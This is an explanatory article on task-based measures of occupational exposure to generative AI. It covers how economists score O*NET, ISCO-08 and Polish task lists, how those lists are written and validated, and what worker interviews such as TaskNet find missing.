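# Task-based measures of occupational exposure to generative AI

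## Occupations as bundles of tasks, and what an exposure score measures

Task-based measures of occupational exposure to generative AI estimate how much of the work in each occupation generative AI could do or speed up. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, speech or computer code on request. To build such a measure, economists take a list of the tasks in each occupation, score each task for what AI can do with it, and average the scores. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all rely on frameworks of this type to describe which workers the technology may affect (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, 2026).

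### Why economists study tasks

In the last decades of the twentieth century, American firms and industries that adopted more computers also employed more college graduates. Economists had documented this pattern many times without explaining what the computers did to cause it. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain it by dividing jobs into tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. They took a "machine's-eye" view of this work and asked which of the tasks a computer could perform.

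They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed instructions, as in monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands the procedure well enough to write it in code, and their examples included driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque. Computers substitute for workers in routine tasks by doing the tasks in their place, and complement workers in nonroutine problem-solving and communication by making them more productive. For example, a lawyer with a fast bibliographic search does better legal research.

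The formal model is short. Output Q comes from routine labour R, nonroutine labour N and computer capital C:

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵇ × Nᵇ, with b between 0 and 1.

R and C add together inside the bracket, so a unit of computing replaces a unit of routine labour, and the wage for routine work cannot stay above the price of computing. Nonroutine labour is outside the bracket, and its marginal product, b × ((R + C)/N)¹⁻ᵇ, rises as firms install more computers. So when computing gets cheaper, pay falls for routine tasks and rises for nonroutine ones, and one person's job may contain both.

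Autor and colleagues tested this on US data for 1960 to 1998, using the government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to measure what each job required. From the 1970s, routine task input fell and nonroutine analytic and interactive input rose, with the shift concentrated in industries that were computerizing quickly. The model explained 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names stayed the same. This is probably the best argument for working with tasks, since a study that only counted people by job title would have missed these changes.

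The distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks does not carry over well to generative AI. These systems learn patterns from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules, and they can draft, summarize and translate. Economists have therefore kept the task framework but replaced the routine/nonroutine distinction with a task-by-task assessment of what the technology can do.

They have also kept the idea that a job is a bundle of tasks. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argued that when machines take over some of these tasks, the ones they cannot do generally gain in value. He borrowed the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, in which one failed step ruins the whole product. The model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Suppose a product needs two steps and each succeeds half the time. Raising the second step's success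 rate to 90 percent lifts the share of good products from 25 to 45 percent, a gain of 20 points. If a machine has already made the first step 90 percent reliable, the same improvement lifts the share from 45 to 81 percent, a gain of 36 points, so a person who does the second step well is more valuable than before.

Autor takes his real-world example, bank tellers, from work by James Bessen. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to roughly 550,000 in 2010. Banks needed over a third fewer tellers per branch, but cheaper branches, along with deregulation, led them to open over 40 percent more urban branches, and tellers spent more of their time selling services. Autor warned against treating this as the rule. Tellers still fell as a share of employment, and a teller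 who could count money but not deal with customers was unlikely to do well.

### Occupational classifications

To score occupations, researchers need an agreed list of them. The international list is the International Standard Classification of Occupations, whose 2008 version is called ISCO-08. The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as the tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. ISCO-08 sorts occupations by the level and type of skill they require into 10 major groups, 43 sub-major groups, 130 minor groups and 436 unit groups. Each finer grouping adds a digit to the occupation's code.

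National classifications are often more detailed than ISCO-08. Poland's adapts ISCO-08 and uses six-digit codes instead of four-digit ones (Poland's Public Employment Services, 2025). For example, a member of parliament has the code 111101 (Statistics Poland, 2025), which falls under the ISCO-08 unit group 1111, Legislators. At six digits the Polish system contains 2,541 occupations and 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many tasks as the ISCO-08 documentation. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, the ILO's current exposure study, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) could therefore start from the Polish tasks and still compile occupation scores at the four-digit level that other countries use.

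The US Standard Occupational Classification does not nest as neatly in the international one, ISCO-08. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) matched its 840 occupations to the international list in an August 2012 conversion table, or "crosswalk". Many matches link one code to several, and the BLS marked some as weak. It matched fundraisers with debt collectors, and computer research scientists with systems analysts, because it found nowhere else in ISCO-08 to put them. Using this table to apply US exposure scores to another country carries over those mismatches. Gmyrek and colleagues also object that even where the titles match, the tasks can differ a good deal between countries, particularly in developing ones.

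### From a task list to an occupation score

The measures differ in nearly every detail, but most follow the same steps.

1. Researchers take a task inventory, a list of the tasks that make up each occupation in a classification. For the United States this is usually O\*NET, the Department of Labor's occupational database, which in version 30.2 holds 18,796 pairings of a task with one of 923 occupations.
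2. They write a scoring rule. Some rules sort tasks into classes, such as the widely borrowed E0 to E3 (no exposure, direct exposure, exposure only with added software, exposure only with image capabilities). Others use a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Raters apply the rule to each task. A rater may be a worker, an AI specialist or a language model.
4. Researchers give each task a weight, ideally the share of working time that it takes up.
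5. They multiply each task's score by its weight and add up the results for the occupation.
6. They merge the occupation scores with employment data, which turns a list of scores into a number of exposed workers.

Joining occupational data from different sources can be complicated even within one country. The BLS has published a method for joining O\*NET to its own employment projections because federal programs implement the same occupational classification differently.

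Steps four and five amount to one formula. For an occupation *k* with tasks *i*,

E(k) = Σ w(k,i) × s(k,i), with the weights w(k,i) adding up to 1,

where s(k,i) is the score of task *i* in that occupation and w(k,i) is its weight. Take the receptionist, whom Chanoi (2026), in *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work*, uses to explain the approach. Receptionists greet visitors, transcribe and proofread. The scores and time shares below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

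| Task | Score | Share of time, busy front desk | Share of time, quiet office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting visitors | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Transcribing | 0.5 | 10% | 40% |
| Proofreading | 1 | 10% | 40% |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.15** | **0.60** |

A simple average of the three scores would give 0.5 for both receptionists. Bouquet (2026) argues that much of the literature uses coarse averages that conflate jobs containing the same exposed tasks but devoting very different shares of work to them.

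Better weights would not fix a deeper problem with the formula, which is that it adds up tasks as if each one's contribution were independent of the others. In the O-ring model, by contrast, the value of one step depends on how well the others go. Chanoi lists such spillovers between tasks among the things the framework cannot capture. The Economic Innovation Group's essay *The Last Ten Per Cent* objects that crossing exposed tasks off a checklist makes a job appear simply to shrink, when the remaining tasks may expand and new ones may appear. The sum is still a reasonable summary of where AI could apply, but a poor guide to what the job will look like afterwards.

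### What exposure means

Exposure is the degree to which AI could do a task or speed it up, but researchers measure it differently. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania count a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Gmyrek and colleagues score tasks from 0, if generative AI cannot automate the task, to 1, if it could do the task with no human operator. A delicate letter that a person drafts with AI in a third of the usual time but must still revise and sign would count in full under the first rule and only in part under the second.

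Exposure scores from different measures are not interchangeable. Chanoi lists three published scores for computer programmers. Michael Webb's measure, which matches the wording of AI patents to tasks, gives them 94, meaning that they have more automatable tasks than 94 percent of the occupations in the sample. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans compare AI capabilities with human abilities and give them 1.272, on an index where manicurists and pedicurists get 0.034. Eloundou and colleagues give them 0.9. Only the 0.9 resembles a share of the job, and it is a share of tasks that AI could speed up. Mouchel and colleagues, who use the same time-halving rule as Eloundou and colleagues, say that their index "is not the share of an occupation that will be automated".

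Exposure is different from adoption, automation, augmentation and job loss. Accounting clerks, for example, record transactions, reconcile bank statements and track down discrepancies. If a new system could do the first two tasks well, the occupation would be exposed even if no employer had bought the system. Adoption begins when firms and clerks use it. Recording transactions is automated if the software does it with no clerk involved. Reconciling statements is augmented if a clerk still does it but finishes sooner or catches more errors. Job loss depends on how much bookkeeping firms want once it costs less, and on who can do the remaining work.

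*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two occupations whose routine tasks were well suited to automation by ordinary computers. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their average real hourly wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

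Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that remained. Computers took over the simpler part of the accounting clerk's job and left problem-solving that requires training, so fewer people qualified for the work and those who did earned more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert part and left counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do. Across 303 occupations, removing expert tasks was associated with lower wages and higher employment, while removing inexpert tasks was associated with higher wages and lower employment. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because rising productivity saturated demand for their output. Under either explanation, an exposure score alone would not have predicted which occupation would grow. Autor's lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* (2026) similarly describe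 AI exposure as "not a sufficient statistic" for automation or for collaboration between worker and machine.

Newer theoretical work suggests that exposure scores miss how a job's tasks are bundled together. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026) that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks", and that the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate the exposed tasks from the rest. Radiology is the standard example of a job whose tasks are hard to separate. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but besides reading scans they talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, summarizing a talk by Garicano, describes the specialty as among the best paid and as hiring at record levels.

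Exposure scores do not measure adoption, which requires separate evidence. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, uses an index for the share of jobs in an occupation that current language models could plausibly augment, but relies on workers' own reports to find out whether technology has removed some of their tasks or created new ones. Data on use, in turn, do not reliably show what AI could do. Mouchel and colleagues observe that little use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for a task may mean that AI does not help with it, or only that people use another product for it.

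### Checking the list and checking the scores

An occupation's exposure score combines a list of the job's tasks with a judgement of what AI can do with them, and either can be wrong. List validation means checking that the task list describes the work people do, for example by watching or interviewing accounting clerks. Score validation means checking that the exposure scores describe what AI can do with those tasks, for example by giving an AI system some bank statements to reconcile. If the list leaves out the hours that clerks spend on the telephone about disputed invoices, the occupation will look more exposed than it is, even if the scores are accurate. If the list is complete but the raters wrongly believe that AI cannot read a scanned statement, the occupation will look less exposed than it is.

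Researchers and statistical agencies have used expert panels to check both the content of occupational profiles and exposure scores, so a claim that "experts validated" a measure is of little use unless readers know which one they checked. For ESCO, the European Commission's catalogue of occupations, experts decided which knowledge, skills and competences belong in each occupational profile, although these are skills and not tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues had specialists from the ILO, the Polish research institute NASK and the Polish labour ministry review Polish workers' ratings of automation potential.

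The two checks also need different people. Gmyrek and colleagues expected managers and professionals to know more about generative AI than workers in elementary occupations, who would understand their own tasks better. Their survey asked the same respondents both kinds of question. For a task such as an actor's "developing one's own artistic concept of a role", the respondent moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far AI could automate it, then said whether they did that task or a similar one in their current job. The second answer identifies raters who know the task at first hand. It cannot validate the task list, because the survey drew each person's tasks at random from a whole major group, such as all professionals. An accountant could be asked about an actor's task, and the accountant's answer would not be evidence of whether actors do it.

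## How official task lists are written and validated

Unlike the ILO's survey of Polish workers, O\*NET asks people with firsthand knowledge of a job about each of its tasks. The Department of Labor describes the process in O\*NET's *2024 OMB Clearance Package* (2024), its request to the Office of Management and Budget, which must approve federal surveys, to keep collecting data until February 2027.

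### Drafting the tasks

Occupational analysts, rather than workers, write the first draft of O\*NET's task statements. They rely mainly on internet sources because this is quicker and cheaper than surveying workers directly. After training in how to word a task, they follow a set sequence of researching the occupation, reviewing the existing statements, revising them and writing new ones. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so an activity that many jobs share, such as preparing a budget, appears many times in slightly different words.

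The analysts' list then goes into a questionnaire, under a short definition of the occupation. According to O\*NET, respondents mark whether each task is relevant to the occupation and rate the relevant ones for frequency and importance. At the end, they can write in relevant tasks that the list lacks.

This is list validation in the strict sense, but it is better at identifying tasks that don't belong than tasks that are missing. A respondent can reject a listed task by ticking a box. To add a missing one, the respondent has to notice that it is absent and describe it, in a booklet that already takes about half an hour and that employees fill in on their own time for $10. By then the respondent has also read someone else's version of the job. The ratings therefore provide good evidence about the listed tasks but very little about how many are missing.

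### Finding people who do the job

O\*NET reaches most of its respondents through their employers. RTI International, the contractor that runs the survey, starts from a commercial list of about 18 million American workplaces. It groups occupations that are often found in the same workplace, such as carpenters and plumbers, so that one call can cover several. RTI's staff call a sampled workplace, find someone who knows which jobs exist there, and ask about up to ten occupations, stopping when they have found five. That contact, often a human resources manager, makes a numbered list of the employees in each occupation. A computer picks line numbers at random, and the contact gives questionnaires to the employees on those lines. RTI samples at most eight people per occupation and 20 in total from one workplace.

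The contact therefore decides who belongs to an occupation by comparing the workplace's jobs with a title and a short description. If a firm's "office coordinator" does most of the tasks O\*NET lists for receptionists, the contact's decision determines whether that person sees the receptionists' task list.

RTI now concentrates on the industries and sizes of workplace where an occupation is most common, provided that these cover at least half of the people in it. Searching more widely had caused problems. For example, employment statistics suggested that a few bricklayers work in hospitals, but RTI's callers often lost credibility when they asked hospitals about them. To see whether the narrower search distorted the results, O\*NET's staff took 18 randomly selected occupations for which they had covered at least 80 percent of workers, cut the data back to the industries that covered 50 percent,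 and recalculated a set of estimates. Almost all the differences were very small, and they were evenly split between positive and negative.

That is reassuring about the national averages O\*NET sets out to measure, but it is no evidence that a hospital bricklayer does the same work as one on a building site. O\*NET states that its estimates should help users tell occupations apart and need not capture all the subtle differences between jobs in different industries. It publishes no results for subgroups of an occupation, partly to protect respondents' privacy and partly because the samples are too small. The standard deviation of each rating gives some idea of how much respondents disagreed, but users cannot tell whether the disagreement is related to industry, firm size or anything else. Receptionists at busy front desks and in quiet offices therefore share one task list, even if their work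 differs.

Participation in the survey has fallen. From 2001 to 2022, 68 percent of eligible workplaces and 63 percent of sampled employees took part, but for 2020 to 2022 the rates were 39 and 48 percent. Multiplying the two recent rates suggests that the survey now reaches roughly 19 percent of its intended sample. For the three years to February 2027, RTI expected to sample 158,050 workplaces to end up with 18,188 employees. It adjusts the results for nonresponse using factors such as industry, region and workplace size, but it cannot correct for differences it does not observe. For example, if the people whose jobs have changed most are also the busiest and least likely to reply, the ratings will lean toward the older version of the job.

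### When experts replace incumbents

O\*NET now relies more on what it calls occupation experts, partly because response rates have fallen. An expert must have worked in the occupation for at least one year, have five years' experience as an incumbent, trainer or supervisor, and have had some experience with the occupation in the past six months. RTI usually samples experts at random from the membership lists of professional and trade associations. O\*NET first used this method for occupations that are hard to sample, such as those with very few workers, those in remote places, and new ones with no employment data.

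In the 2024 application, O\*NET (2024) estimated that experts had historically covered about 25 percent of occupations and could cover 40 percent by February 2027. It planned to complete at most 100 occupations a year, 60 of them using experts. Its own earlier research had made incumbents the preferred source for most of the questionnaire, so the shift looks like a concession to cost and response rates rather than a judgement that experts know the work better. Experts may still know the work as well as incumbents do. A 2006 comparison by Tsacoumis and Van Iddekinge, which O\*NET cites, found no clear evidence that either incumbents or trained analysts gave better ratings, but it covered the skills that jobs require, not their tasks.

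Moving an occupation from employees to experts also reduces the number of people who check its task list. Every sampled employee answers the task questions plus one of three general questionnaires, which RTI assigns at random. An occupation is complete when each of the three has at least 15 usable returns, so at least 45 employees have normally seen the task list. Each expert fills in all three questionnaires, and the target is at least 20 experts. In practice both methods exceed these minimums, and the plans for 2024 to 2027 work out at about 150 employees for each occupation surveyed through employers and 34 experts for each of the others.

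Who the experts are probably matters more than how many there are. A trainer or supervisor may know the full range of an occupation's tasks better than someone a year into the job, but may also describe how people should do the work rather than how they do it. Members of a professional association may differ from colleagues who never joined. O\*NET does not weight the experts' answers to match the workforce, because the experts are not a random sample of the occupation.

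### Core and supplemental tasks

O\*NET uses the ratings to sort tasks into core and supplemental. *Task Statements*, the documentation for O\*NET's task file, defines a task as core if at least 67 percent of respondents call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. All other rated tasks are supplemental, either because their average importance is too low or because too few respondents call them relevant, however important they are to the people who do them.

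The published file has one row per task. This one describes survey researchers, the people who design and run opinion polls and similar studies.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Occupation code | 19-3022.00 |
| Task ID | 7550 |
| Task | "Conduct surveys and collect data, using methods such as interviews, questionnaires, focus groups …" |
| Task type | Core |
| Incumbents responding | 26 |
| Date | 08/2025 |
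| Domain source | Occupational Expert |

The row's "incumbents responding" value of 26 is easy to misread, because the domain source lists these people as occupation experts, some of whom may supervise or train survey researchers instead of doing the job. Both fields are needed to tell whether incumbents validated a task. The date is the month in which O\*NET last updated the entry, and it varies by occupation within a single release.

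With 26 experts, a single answer can decide whether a task is core or supplemental. If 18 of them call a task relevant, its relevance is 69 percent and it can be core. If 17 do, its relevance is 65 percent and it is supplemental. Importance ratings are uncertain too. Across O\*NET's five-point scales, when 15 to 25 people respond, the typical 95 percent confidence interval extends 0.6 points either side of the average, and for one scale in twenty it extends 1.1 points or more. If task importance ratings are about as precise as ratings on the other scales, an average of 3.3 is hard to distinguish from one of 2.9. O\*NET's companion *Task Ratings* file gives the sample size, standard error and confidence interval for each rating and flags those with low precision, so researchers can check how certain a classification is before they use it.

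Supplemental tasks stay on the list, so an exposure score that is a simple average over all tasks gives a task that a third of respondents recognize the same weight as one that everybody does every day. Averaging over core tasks alone avoids this, but it discards tasks that may take up much of the working week for a specialized minority.

Neither approach supplies the shares of working time needed as weights in the exposure formula. O\*NET records how often people do a task, not how long it takes. For example, a survey researcher might spend ten minutes every morning checking response rates and a month each year writing one large report. The daily check scores much higher on frequency, though the report takes about four times as many hours. Importance ratings do not help much, since a brief task can be vital. Researchers who use either rating as a weight are assuming something about time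 that the survey did not test.

### How new tasks get onto the list

*Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how O\*NET handles tasks that survey respondents write in. Reviewers use the write-in statements to decide whether the occupation needs a new task and, if it does, develop a statement for it. O\*NET first publishes this statement separately as an "emerging task", then includes it in a later round of the survey, where new respondents rate its relevance, importance and frequency. Klein and colleagues automate some of the review steps with language-processing software, which makes the process faster and increases its output.

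Analysts draw on research into new technologies and information from professional associations, as well as on workers, to identify emerging tasks, according to *Emerging Tasks*, O\*NET's documentation of the file. Some entries only reword an existing task. For facilities managers, for example, O\*NET lists a proposal to replace "Plan, administer, and control budgets" with "Plan, create, and manage budgets", and a new task, reviewing and approving payroll. Both date from August 2024 and came from incumbents.

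Suggested tasks can stay in the same file for a long time. It still contains one that incumbents suggested for geothermal production managers in July 2011, conducting employee safety training, and one for hydroelectric production managers from July 2016, training employees in power plant operations. Both look like ordinary parts of a manager's job that the analysts' list had missed, rather than results of new technology, and a study that scored only the main task file would have left them out for years.

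The regular updates are also slow. At 100 occupations a year, O\*NET would need more than nine years to update all 923, though it has recently been faster. According to O\*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release contained new task ratings for 205 occupations and emerging tasks for 49. It brought the number of occupations with data from incumbents or experts to 912 and the task file to 18,838 statements, but most occupations still had older ratings. The *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which O\*NET replaced, had the same problem. Its compilers carried over most of the ratings in the 1977 edition, often from the 1950s and 1960s, because they found field visits too slow and expensive.

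One of O\*NET's tables counts all 923 occupations as updated in 2025. The table includes an occupation if any of its data has changed, including the software named in job advertisements, so the figure is not evidence that anyone reviewed the tasks again.

This delay complicates studies of exposure to generative AI. If accounting clerks now spend part of the day checking reconciliations drafted by software, that task will be missing from their list until a survey respondent writes it in or an analyst notices it, and it will have no ratings until a later survey. Until then, exposure studies will apply up-to-date scores to a somewhat outdated task list.

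O\*NET has started to use AI for some of its other data. In December 2025 it updated its data on work styles, the personal characteristics that suit the work, for 891 occupations using a method that combines AI with expert judgement. The task ratings in the 2026 release still came from people. That seems worth preserving, at least for exposure research. If language models drafted and rated the task lists and then also scored the tasks for exposure, a mistaken idea of what a job involves could pass through every stage without being checked by anyone who does the job.

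The O\*NET data that comes from people also has critics. *The O\*NET content model*, a review of the database's questionnaires, calls their scope and sampling impressive but finds gaps, duplication, and wording that is often vague or too complex. Its criticism concerns the general scales for skills and working conditions, which are more abstract than the task statements. A worker asked whether the job includes consulting clients about their survey needs has a concrete question to answer, which is a good reason to trust the task data more than the rest.

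### DACUM workshops

In a DACUM ("Developing a Curriculum") workshop, workers write a task list together and other workers check it afterwards, whereas O\*NET's respondents never meet and react to a list that somebody else wrote. The method began in Canada in the 1960s, and vocational colleges and training bodies use it to decide what a course should teach.

A workshop usually goes as follows.

1. The organizer recruits a panel of about five to twelve experienced workers with a reputation for doing the job well, ideally from different employers.
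2. A trained facilitator, who runs the discussion but does not contribute to its content, leads the panel for about two days.
3. The panel agrees on what the occupation covers and names its duties, the broad areas of responsibility. For an accounting clerk, one duty might be "maintain supplier accounts".
4. Under each duty the panel lists tasks, each of which begins with a verb and names what the worker acts on, such as "reconcile supplier statements". The members argue over wording, merge duplicates and put the tasks in order.
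5. The organizer sends the finished chart to a larger group of workers and supervisors, who rate the tasks, for instance on importance, and point out errors.

The method's main advantage is the discussion. When one clerk mentions disputed invoices, the others may remember the hours they spend on the telephone about them. People who fill out a questionnaire alone don't get these reminders. A workshop is therefore better suited to finding missing tasks, which O\*NET's questionnaire does least well.

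A dozen panelists cannot represent a large occupation, and a confident member can sway the others. Panels of top performers may also describe the job at its best, including tasks that average workers rarely get to do. The survey in the last step is meant to catch these errors, so a chart produced without it reflects only the panel's opinion. Even a verified chart gives only tasks and ratings unless the organizer also asks for shares of working time. Each workshop covers one occupation, so covering a whole economy would take hundreds of panels, which is probably why exposure studies start from O\*NET or an occupational classification.

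### The ISCO-08 and Polish lists

ISCO-08 lists typical tasks under each of its 436 unit groups to help coders at statistical offices sort jobs into comparable groups. The ILO developed the classification in consultation with national statistical offices and classification specialists. A meeting that included representatives of governments, employers and workers adopted its group structure in December 2007. Unlike for O\*NET, no panel of people working in the occupations rated the individual tasks. The descriptions reflect work as it was at that time, before generative AI and much of today's office software.

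Poland's list is newer and much longer. The labour ministry maintains it under an August 2014 regulation, which the government has amended several times. Gmyrek and colleagues date its latest "validation" to 1 January 2025, but the term refers to the ministry's upkeep of the classification. They mention no survey or panel of workers who checked the tasks as part of that upkeep.

They did run a more limited check of their own. They wrote a program that downloaded the job description and tasks from each occupation's web page, then compared the result with the ministry's own table of occupations. This shows that they copied the list correctly, but it is not evidence that the list describes what Polish workers do. They left out the armed forces, which had no specific tasks, and any other occupation without a task list.

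| List | Occupations | Tasks | Tasks per occupation | Did incumbents or experts rate each task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O\*NET, August 2026 | 923 | 18,838 | 20 | Yes, for nearly all occupations |
| Polish classification, 2025 | 2,541 | 29,753 | 12 | No such survey reported |
| ISCO-08 | 436 | 3,265 | 7 | No |

The Polish list has the most tasks because it divides work into more occupations, but O\*NET is usually more detailed for any single occupation. The Polish list is also much less detailed for clerical support workers, the group in which Gmyrek and colleagues find the highest exposure, than for professionals. It has 768 tasks for 71 clerical occupations, less than 3 percent of the total, and 8,715 tasks for 721 professional occupations, or 29 percent. Each clerical unit group has about 28 Polish tasks on average, compared with about 95 for each professional unit group, so an error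 in one clerical task has more effect on the unit group's score.

Neither the Polish nor the ISCO-08 list includes workers' ratings of how important or frequent each task is. The lists therefore have no equivalent of O\*NET's distinction between core and supplemental tasks, and researchers have little basis for giving one task more weight than another. An ISCO-08 unit group has about seven tasks, so each makes up about a seventh of a simple average, whether it takes an hour a month or most of the week.

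Differences between countries raise the same difficulty as differences between employers, on a larger scale. Gmyrek and colleagues chose Poland partly because it sits between the richest countries and the emerging economies, and they argue that its widespread internet access makes it a fair guide to the upper limit of what generative AI could automate. This argument is reasonable as far as technology goes, but it doesn't establish whether a Polish clerk and a Kenyan clerk do the same tasks. Only people who do the job in each country could confirm that.

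## What worker interviews find missing from official lists

Having workers describe their jobs without seeing an official list can reveal what the list leaves out. *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) did this for six occupations and compared the result with O\*NET. An earlier project by the Stanford SALT Lab also drew on workers' first-hand accounts, but it started from O\*NET's tasks, so it was not designed to find tasks that O\*NET lacks.

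### From interviews to task statements

Wang and colleagues used an interview system to collect descriptions of everyday work from 132 workers in six occupations. The system standardized these into 2,726 task reports, then combined the reports into 202 task statements. Analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted the statements, and another 318 workers in these occupations submitted 7,923 ratings of the tasks' relevance and importance, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). That is about 53 raters per occupation, more than O\*NET plans for an occupation it surveys through experts and far fewer than for one it surveys through employers.

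The raters do these jobs, so their answers count as validation of the list. The analysts' acceptance is weaker evidence. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, points out that acceptance does not mean O\*NET has added the statements to its public database. The analysts also may not have been fully independent. One of TaskNet's six authors is Phil Lewis, and McKay, Putka and Lewis (2026), in *An AI-Based Process for Content Tagging References in the O\*NET Reference List*, list a Phil Lewis as an employee of the National Center for O\*NET Development. If this is the same person, as seems likely, the analysts were reviewing a colleague's work.

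At least some of the workers probably came through Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. Its *IT Project Manager* listing offered $57 an hour for an online survey or interview of up to 30 minutes, as part of a study meant to produce a more accurate version of O\*NET. The *Software Developer* listing offered $64 an hour for the same study, and the *Lawyer* listing, now closed, also recruited for it. If these were the TaskNet interviews, each worker had less than a minute and a half per task, which is enough time to name a task but hardly enough to explain it. People who sign up with Mercor probably also use AI more than their colleagues do, so they may mention AI-related tasks more often.

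Wang and colleagues used AI to merge the reports into task statements, each combining 13 or 14 reports on average, and the way it merged them affects the results. Suppose one accounting clerk mentions asking a supplier for a missing invoice and another mentions disputing an incorrect one. The software could keep both tasks or merge them into "resolve invoice problems with suppliers". The choice changes the length of the list, and therefore the weight of every task in a simple average. A language model might also drop an unusual report, or reword it to resemble statements from its training data. The 318 raters could mark a mistaken statement as irrelevant, but they were rating a finished list, so they were probably no more able than O\*NET's respondents to notice a missing task.

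### How the two lists compare

Of TaskNet's 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in version 31.0 of O\*NET and 58 refined an existing task. The other 65 presumably repeat what O\*NET already had.

| Comparison, six occupations | TaskNet | O\*NET 31.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements | 202 | 118 |
| Share of the other list's statements that it matches | 75% | 61% |
| Share of tasks reported by held-out workers that it covers | 89% | 79% |
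| Share of activities in job postings that it covers | 72.5% | 70.2% |

The 61 percent follows from the 79 statements that O\*NET lacks. The "held-out" workers are people whose accounts Wang and colleagues did not use to build the list. Testing on them guards against TaskNet scoring well only because it contains what its own interviewees said.

O\*NET lacks 39 percent of TaskNet's statements yet covers 79 percent of the tasks that held-out workers reported. This is probably because the comparison of lists counts each statement once, while the coverage test counts a common task every time a worker mentions it. If so, most of the 79 missing tasks are ones that fairly few workers mention, and O\*NET covers ordinary daily work better than the count of missing tasks suggests.

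The held-out test also favours TaskNet in two ways. TaskNet has 71 percent more statements, and a longer list usually covers more. The held-out workers described their jobs in the same kind of interview, so the test cannot detect whether the format leads people to talk about some parts of their work and forget others.

Job postings do not have this weakness, because employers write them for another purpose. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) uses a large collection of postings as a source of occupational data. TaskNet's lead shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.3 when judged against postings, despite its longer list. This does not necessarily count against the interviews, since postings are advertisements and may leave out much of what workers do each day. O\*NET's analysts also draft tasks mainly from internet sources, which may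 bring their wording closer to that of postings. The interviews seem to capture more of what workers say they do and about the same amount of what employers say they want.

TaskNet also has gaps. It matched 75 percent of O\*NET's 118 tasks, so roughly 30 tasks on the official list have no equivalent in TaskNet. Some may be obsolete, and others may be rare or seasonal tasks that no worker mentioned. If one worker in twenty would mention a task, the chance that it never comes up in 22 interviews is 0.95²², or about one in three. These gaps are a good reason to add TaskNet's statements to the official list instead of replacing it.

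Little of the difference between the lists seems to come from AI. EconoTimes reports that Mercor's own research post traced five new or changed tasks to AI adoption, including designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. Even if all five are among the 137 new or refined statements, they account for less than 4 percent of the total. The rest presumably describe work that people were already doing and that the official list had missed or described poorly. A general database may never be detailed enough for fields that change quickly, and *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a separate system to track the automation of AI research.

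### How a new list changes exposure scores

When Wang and colleagues estimated exposure from the alternative lists, some estimates rose and others fell. This suggests that official lists leave out work that AI could do as well as informal and interpersonal tasks, such as the accounting clerk's telephone calls about disputed invoices, which AI does less easily than paperwork.

With the scoring rule held fixed, the size of the change is simple to work out. If a list has *n* tasks with an average score of E, and researchers add *m* tasks with an average score of *t*, the new average is

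E + (m / (n + m)) × (t − E).

The score therefore rises if the new tasks are more exposed than the old ones and falls if they are less exposed. O\*NET lists about 20 tasks for each of the six occupations, and TaskNet adds about 13. A hypothetical score of 0.50 would fall to 0.38 if the 13 new tasks averaged 0.2 and rise to 0.62 if they averaged 0.8.

Such changes are large enough to alter an occupation's rank, but a simple average probably exaggerates them. If the 13 new tasks take up only a tenth of working time, weighting by time would move the score to 0.47 or 0.53. Neither the raters' judgments of relevance and importance nor O\*NET's ratings show what share of working time each task takes.

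Errors in both directions matter less for national totals than for individual occupations, since they may partly cancel out when researchers add up millions of workers. Six occupations are too few to establish how completely the errors cancel, or to estimate the typical error, especially if the sample leans toward professional work done on computers, as Mercor's listings suggest.

Extending the method to all 923 occupations in O\*NET, with as many interviews and raters per occupation, would take about 20,000 interviews and 49,000 raters. Together, that is nearly four times the number of employees O\*NET expected to respond over three years. Using software to conduct or process the interviews makes them cheaper, but the raters still have to be people who do the job.

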